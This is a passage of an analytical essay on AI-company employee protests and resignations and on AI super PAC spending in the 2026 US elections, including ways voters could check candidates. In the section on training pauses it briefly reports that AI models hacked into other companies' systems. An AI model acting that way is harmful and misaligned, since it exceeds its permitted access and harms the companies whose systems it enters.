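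These accounts come from people who gave up on their employers. Someone who stayed because they had persuaded a manager to delay a risky release would not appear in an article about people who left. The interviews give a good idea of why people resign but can't show how often arguing from inside a company works.

### Two employee letters

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter *We Will Not Be Divided* in February 2026. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both companies signed Pentagon contracts anyway. OpenAI later amended its contract, and the letter may have contributed to that change.

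When some staff raised concerns about the Pentagon work, Altman mentioned American military action in Iran and Venezuela and told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28 with more than 1,100 signatures from employees of AI companies. In September, Nolan put the number above 1,300. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research on its successors.

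The Straits Times reports that Amodei signed the letter himself. A letter that a chief executive is happy to sign probably puts little pressure on him. The signatories asked the government to act but did not threaten to stop work if it refused. This made the letter much easier to sign than the conditional pledge some researchers have proposed, and a weaker test of how far employees would go. But it did show staff at rival companies that many of their counterparts shared their worries, which would help if they ever wanted to organise a walkout.

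### The September calls for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of September 12 called for companies and governments to slow the development of the most powerful AI. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

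Amodei's essay and the accord both came within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, but the timing alone does not show that the resignation prompted either. Amodei partly linked his own call to the resignation by telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon. paddo treats the essay as a reply to Coxon, noting that it opened with two of his concerns, self-improving AI and the summer's hacking.

But Amodei already held much of this view. In June he had told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if all the AI companies and countries agreed, and he had signed the July letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and international coordination before Coxon said anything. The hacking incidents gave every company a reason to talk about slowing down whether or not anyone resigned. Coxon may have made Amodei publish sooner or speak more bluntly, but nobody outside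 Anthropic can tell.

The connection with the White House accord is weaker still. Nobody has published evidence that the resignations led to it, and outside auditors are a much weaker measure than the temporary ban Coxon had in mind.

Senator Bernie Sanders responded directly to Coxon, agreeing with the warning and saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Coxon gave him a good argument for the bill, but he was already drafting it and would probably have introduced it anyway.

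*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives more credit to employees in general, and describes elite researchers as reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. That is plausible, because a company that depends on a few hundred rare specialists has to care what they think. Such influence would also explain why the companies' leaders started to sound more like their worried staff. But leaders can change what they say more easily than how fast their companies train models.

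### Leaving quietly, leaving publicly and staying to argue

The effects of quiet departures are the hardest to find. A company may lose a valuable researcher and take months to replace them, but outsiders don't hear about it, and colleagues may assume the person wanted a rest. Rotblat's departure is a rare case where historians know the reason, and his absence made no visible difference to the bomb.

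Public resignations get attention, and they have worked best when the person leaving exposed something specific that embarrassed the company and was easy to fix. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements are the clearest example. General warnings have achieved much less. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and warned that ChatGPT could use people's most private confessions to manipulate them (CNN, 2026). She was objecting to the company's plans for advertising, which OpenAI went ahead with anyway.

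Employees who stayed have won larger concessions than those who left, as at Google in 2018. Many employees protested there, and managers could meet their demand by cancelling one contract. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 were also still employed there, and they would have had much less influence after leaving. But Google and OpenAI staff who objected to Pentagon work in 2026 did much worse, perhaps because the government was pressing just as hard for the opposite outcome.

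Staying to argue can also be risky. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they fear it will go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say.

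Coxon's case suggests that leaving and staying can reinforce each other. Albert Hirschman saw something similar in East Germany. Coxon could speak freely because he had resigned, and Hubinger and Marks made the warning more credible because they still worked at Anthropic. If they had also resigned, they might have drawn more attention, but Anthropic would have lost two of the people best placed to make its models safer.

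The resignations that have affected AI the most may be those of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They promised a more responsible approach, and Anthropic has since published a lot of safety research and refused the Pentagon's terms. It has also become a leader in the race that Coxon condemned. Whether the founders made the world safer by leaving depends on the same disputed question as whether to work at Anthropic.

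### Have refusals slowed a project or made hiring harder?

Google gave up its part of Project Maven, but no frontier company is known to have abandoned a model because too few people were willing to build it. The best candidate for a slowdown came in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls. Nolan says that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training "partly in response" to the growing concern that had produced the July letter. The immediate reason was to investigate how their models had hacked into other companies' systems. Huamani mentions pauses only in some evaluations, which would slow development less than pausing training.

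Even if the employees deserve much of the credit, two weeks is a short delay. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic's later delay was longer, at least six weeks, but neither company has said it was short of staff.

There is little sign that refusals have made hiring difficult, either. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, young researchers with doctorates were constantly queuing at OpenAI's stand, according to The Information. The month before, Noam Shazeer, one of Google's best-known AI researchers, agreed to join OpenAI. This was before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether he put anyone off. A long queue also doesn't mean the company can find people as good as those who leave.

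A bad reputation can in principle deter applicants. In 2019 CNBC reported that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. The fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. Facebook disputed the figures, and its workforce still grew by about a quarter in 2019. A company may be able to make up for many refusals by making more offers or better ones.

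Most technology workers are also in a weaker position than they were in 2018. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that they have lost much of their power over employers, especially because of AI, and will have to organise at work to find new sources of it. This decline is compatible with Curi's account of powerful researchers, because a frontier company can replace an ordinary programmer much more easily than a top researcher. But even top researchers may not keep this advantage for long. In July an OpenAI researcher told The Information that the company's GPT-5.6 model was already better at AI research than most human interns.

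## Withholding votes and donations from candidates backed by AI money

AI companies, their executives and their investors paid for a lot of advertising in the 2026 US elections. Some people who object to AI refuse to vote for or donate to the candidates who benefit. This takes more research than cancelling ChatGPT, because two rival groups of AI donors want opposite laws, and candidates don't control what either group spends.

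### Who spends the money

Most of the money goes through super PACs, which buy their own advertisements for or against a candidate, spending that US law calls independent expenditures. The best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Greg Brockman, whose donations to a pro-Trump super PAC helped start QuitGPT, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna.

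Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override state AI laws. It supports Democrats through its affiliate Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. A third affiliate, Building the Future, promotes data centres.

The Public First network wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI. It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, including $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic stipulated that the money can't be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition probably matters less than it seems to, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for other work and ask its other donors to pay for elections.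 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million himself.

Two smaller groups attack candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together from Democratic Party donors.

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 races, by Gage's count. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which is presumably higher because that tracker counts a slightly different set of groups. Neither total is final, since the groups' last campaign reports were not due until December 3.

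Donors gave far more than the groups spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals at over $180 million by late September, including gifts to non-profits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Much of the rest probably went to staff, lobbying and AI advertisements that didn't mention a candidate.

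### Refusing all AI money or only some of it

A voter who wants AI companies out of politics and a voter who wants stricter AI laws will often reject different candidates. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. The first voter would reject Bores because of that support, but the second would probably vote for him.

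Even the first voter did not have a straightforward choice. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million attacking Bores, which helped all his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, therefore benefited from AI money even if none of it went toward promoting him.

People also disagree about what counts as AI money. Tomorrow Together campaigns about AI but is funded by ordinary Democratic donors, so a voter who objects to corporate influence may not object to it. Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify because some of its donors work for AI companies. A voter who rejects all AI money will mostly be rejecting money from groups that want more regulation, since they spent 61% of the total.

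### How to check a candidate

The first step is to find out who is paying for advertisements about the candidate. An advertisement has to name the group behind it, but it might not mention AI. Common Dreams quotes Ryan Cooper of *The American Prospect*, who warns that groups representing unpopular industries tend to attack their enemies over something unrelated, such as housing or jobs. A voter could see dozens of Leading the Future's advertisements without learning what the group wants.

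The Federal Election Commission lists independent expenditures on its website. Searching for a candidate's name shows which groups spent money, how much, and whether they supported or opposed the candidate. Searching by group is less reliable, because a search for "Leading the Future" won't bring up everything that Think Big and American Mission spent.

Donors' names can take longer to appear. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Building the Future reported no donations up to the end of September, then spent $400,000 supporting a Senate candidate in October. Voters could then see the spending but not who had paid for it.

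Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, built a website called AI Money Watch to make these searches easier. At its launch, shortly before the New York primary, it listed 13 candidates endorsed by Leading the Future and 21 races in which Leading the Future had spent money. It doesn't cover Public First, so a candidate with millions of dollars of support from Anthropic's allies could seem to have no AI money behind them.

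Tech Influence Watch, by the writer Molly White, covers both sides. Its *Election results* page separates super PAC support, super PAC opposition and direct contributions. It also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was about twice that of AI groups. The page lists $2.8 million of super PAC support for Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from the Bronx, but a voter would have to look further to see how much of it concerned AI.

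A voter can then check the candidate's record. *Newsweek*'s AI Policy Scorecard rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. The overall score combines safety, jobs, regulation, national security and data centres, so a member who wants strict safety testing and a data centre in every county might end up in the middle. Challengers have no score, so a voter has to look at any work they have done in state or local government.

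A voter can also ask the candidate for a public position on a specific question, such as whether they would vote for a federal law that overrides state AI laws, or whether they would make companies test their most powerful models before release. Asking about "common-sense regulation" is nearly useless, because Leading the Future says it supports that too, but its non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, opposes state-level rules.

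Candidates don't control what a super PAC spends and may not have wanted its help. They can't legally coordinate with it on its advertisements. They can publicly ask it to stop, but it can ignore them. Colin McGlynn, who advises Demand Progress on AI, told Cooper that candidates who "take the money" from opponents of regulation lose credibility. That criticism is fair if a candidate asked for the support or adopted the donors' policies. But if voters punished every candidate a super PAC supported, a super PAC could defeat a candidate it opposed by running television ads praising them.

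Direct donations are better evidence because a candidate's campaign receives them and can send them back. If a Leading the Future donor has also given to the campaign, a voter can reasonably ask the candidate to return the money.

Finally, a voter can withhold a vote from an AI-backed candidate by leaving that race blank or by voting for the rival. Voting for the rival hurts the candidate twice as much, since it takes away one vote and gives one to the rival. If a candidate won by 3,000 votes, 1,501 of their supporters could have reversed the result by switching, but 3,001 would have had to leave the race blank.

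For someone who can't stand the rival candidate, withholding a donation is easier than withholding a vote. The Leading the Future super PAC network reportedly spent $4.8 million on one Senate race, and about 48,000 people would each have to withhold $100 to cancel that out. The number may be lower, because stations must offer candidates their cheapest advertising rates shortly before an election but can charge super PACs more. If a super PAC paid twice as much for the same airtime, 24,000 people would be enough.

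### Pledges to refuse AI money

Some campaigners would rather get a promise from candidates before anyone spends money on them, and have offered them a pledge called the AI Pact. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, has called on politicians to refuse AI money.

A candidate who pledges to refuse donations from AI companies gives up very little, because federal law already bars corporations from giving to candidates directly. A stricter pledge would cover executives, major investors and company PACs, which collect money from employees. It should also specify whether it applies to donors who want more regulation, since candidates could otherwise sign the same pledge and mean different things by it.

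Candidates can't promise to keep super PACs out of a race, but two rivals can agree to a financial penalty for outside help. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the cost of the ads to a charity chosen by the other. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air. The same arrangement could work for AI money, but a candidate who expects to gain more from outside spending than the opponent will probably refuse. It would also be hard to negotiate in a crowded primary.

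### One vote's chance of deciding a race

One vote is far more likely to matter in a close, low-turnout primary than in a safe general election. Suppose that 80,000 other people vote in a primary between two candidates, and that either could win by up to 8,000 votes, with every possible margin equally likely. Because the number of voters is even, the margin must be even too, so there are 8,001 possible results, one of which is a tie. If officials break a tie by drawing lots, a voter who switches from the AI-backed candidate to the rival has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of changing the winner. A voter who abstains instead has about a 1 in 16,000 chance.

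Suppose 300,000 other people vote in the general election, which the favourite usually wins by 100,000 votes. There might be 1 chance in 1,000 that a scandal makes the race close enough for either candidate to win by up to 30,000 votes. That gives 30,001 equally likely margins, so the chance that switching one vote changes the winner is about 1 in 30 million. The same person's vote in the primary was about 3,750 times as likely to change the winner.

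These figures depend on how close each race is, and a vote in a primary with a clear favourite could be as unlikely to change the result as one in the general election. But by the same threshold argument used for chickens, even a small chance of changing the result can be worth taking if the result matters to many people.

The difference between primaries and general elections matters especially for AI money because so much of it goes to safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs back candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their record. Fairshake, the largest of them, won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

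A voter who wants to reject a favourite of this kind probably has to do so before November, in the primary. In some states, including New York, only people registered with a party can vote in its primary, and members of another party have to switch months in advance.

### The cost of voting on a single issue

A member of Congress votes on taxes, health care, war and much else. A voter who chooses a candidate only for their position on AI gives up any say over the rest.

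The chance of casting the deciding vote doesn't help with this choice, because it applies equally to the benefits and the costs. Suppose a voter rates the rival 3 points better on AI but 5 points worse on everything else. By that rating, voting for the rival makes things 2 points worse if the vote decides the race, and makes no difference if it doesn't. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may put the rival's advantage on AI at 500 points instead of 3, but they should first be fairly sure that the two candidates would vote differently on AI.

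Voters usually give up less by withholding a vote in a primary, where candidates from the same party agree on most issues. They can give up a great deal in a general election. A conservative in South Carolina who disliked the AI money behind the Republican senator Darline Graham could vote for a Democrat in protest, but might also help to change which party controlled the Senate. Leaving the race blank would carry half the risk and do half as much to defeat Graham.

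Vote counts, like cancelled subscriptions, don't show people's reasons. A voter can explain theirs in a short letter to the campaign without compromising on other issues.

### The Bores race and the other primaries

The New York primary in June was the biggest contest over AI money in 2026. Bores was one of nine candidates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. He was a state assembly member and former Palantir employee who ran partly on having helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most powerful AI models. Sledge calculates that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, or 42% of their spending on primaries. Stan reports a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him.

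Bores came second to Lasher. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

Calvin may be right that the attacks made Bores famous, but Public First must have helped too, since it spent nearly twice as much promoting him as Leading the Future spent attacking him. The result doesn't show that voters rejected AI money, although the candidate with the most AI money behind him lost. It doesn't show that they rejected regulation either. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher, who won, also supports regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres.

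Leading the Future might still consider the money well spent if the spending frightened other politicians. A Utah race decided the same day went less well for the group. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate after criticising AI super PACs during the campaign.

Other candidates won despite AI money or a dispute over a data centre. Torres won his primary in the Bronx with the support of almost all of that $2.8 million. Earlier in the year, Leading the Future spent over $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who also had help from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups and won a Democratic primary in Illinois. In Utah, the Republican congressman Blake Moore beat a challenger who had criticised his position on a huge proposed data centre. Moore had not opposed the project, but he said local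 people should have a say over its use of water.

### November's results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and most of the Republicans AI groups supported in competitive races lost. The table shows some of these races. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Estimates for South Carolina range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in press reports.

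| Race | Candidate | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $3.2–4.8 million for her, from the Leading the Future network | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,428 for him, from the Leading the Future network | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 for her in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
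| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Just over $1 million for him, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 for her, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Ashley Hinson (Republican) | $171,000 for her, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 for him in the primary, from Public First | Lost |
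| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $263,000 for him in the primary, from Public First | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $977,000 for him in the primary, from You Can Push Back, which campaigns for AI regulation; $600,000 against his opponent, from Public First | Won |

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races that Gage counts. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive but reaches much the same conclusion. It also says groups that favour AI safety "won big", which is a little generous because, although the Democrats Public First backed won, most of its Republicans lost.

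Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the most impressive record, as all 10 candidates they opposed lost. Their separate totals add up to 11 because both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted. Nine of the 10 were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but local reasons might.

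Votes on data centres were even more lopsided. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centres and other developments.

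### Did voters punish AI money?

Public First's results suggest that party mattered much more than AI money. The network supported candidates from both parties with the same aim, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation, Singer should have won.

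The Democrats had plenty of other advantages. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) mentions high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party, though he thinks few people expected such a large victory.

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a *New York Times*/Siena poll asked voters an open-ended question about their most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main influence on only 1% of votes. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

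These results can all be true, because a voter who cares most about the cost of living can also call data centres a major factor, especially if they blame data centres for a higher electricity bill. The exit poll question let people choose as many major factors as they liked, so it shows that many voters were thinking about AI but not that it changed their votes. Someone who would have voted Democratic anyway could have given the same answer.

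Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) interprets the exit poll as evidence that data centres hurt Republicans, but also reports that Democrats who emphasised them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates from both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't gain much by opposing them. Another possible explanation is that Democrats ran these advertisements more in districts that were already hard for them to win. According to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races attacked technology companies or data centres in their advertising.

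Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters on its scorecard. This would mean little if a similar share of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. The parties' average scores were close on most AI issues but not on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so a high score may partly reflect party membership in a bad year for Republicans.

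Local anger about data centres probably lost some candidates votes. In an August survey, researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 65% of American adults opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. They argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that this anger and the Democratic victory are related. A Republican who supported an unpopular project could plausibly lose some loyal voters over it. But the survey measured what people thought of data centres two months before the election, not why they voted as they did.

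Individual races offer some support. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees the Democrats' surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign that data centres mattered. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" in advertisements portraying Graham as more interested in the president's data centre than in people's bills. AI money made the nickname more damaging, but Andrews also attacked Graham over a building, the cost of living and Trump, so a vote for Andrews could have been about any of these.

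The ballot measures are much clearer evidence because they concerned only data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a *Newsweek* event that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in areas that voted for restrictions. Many people must therefore have voted against a data centre and also for candidates from the Republican Party, which was friendlier to data centres.

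Researchers could test the effect of AI money more directly by comparing pairs of districts with similar voting histories, where a super PAC spent heavily in one and not in the other, to see whether its candidate did worse than expected. They could do the same with districts that had a disputed data centre. An even better test would be an experiment in which campaigners told a random half of the voters in a primary who was paying for a candidate's advertisements, then asked both halves how they had voted.

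Hashim's conclusion that AI rarely decided votes outside the ballot measures and some local races seems right for now. There is little sign that voters punished candidates just for being backed by AI money. Torres and Moskowitz won with that backing, and most voters had probably never heard of Leading the Future. But voters may have punished some of what the money stands for, since Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI added to anger about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich.

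Politicians and donors reacted to public hostility. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC's power depends partly on politicians' fear of becoming its next target. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November and to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.
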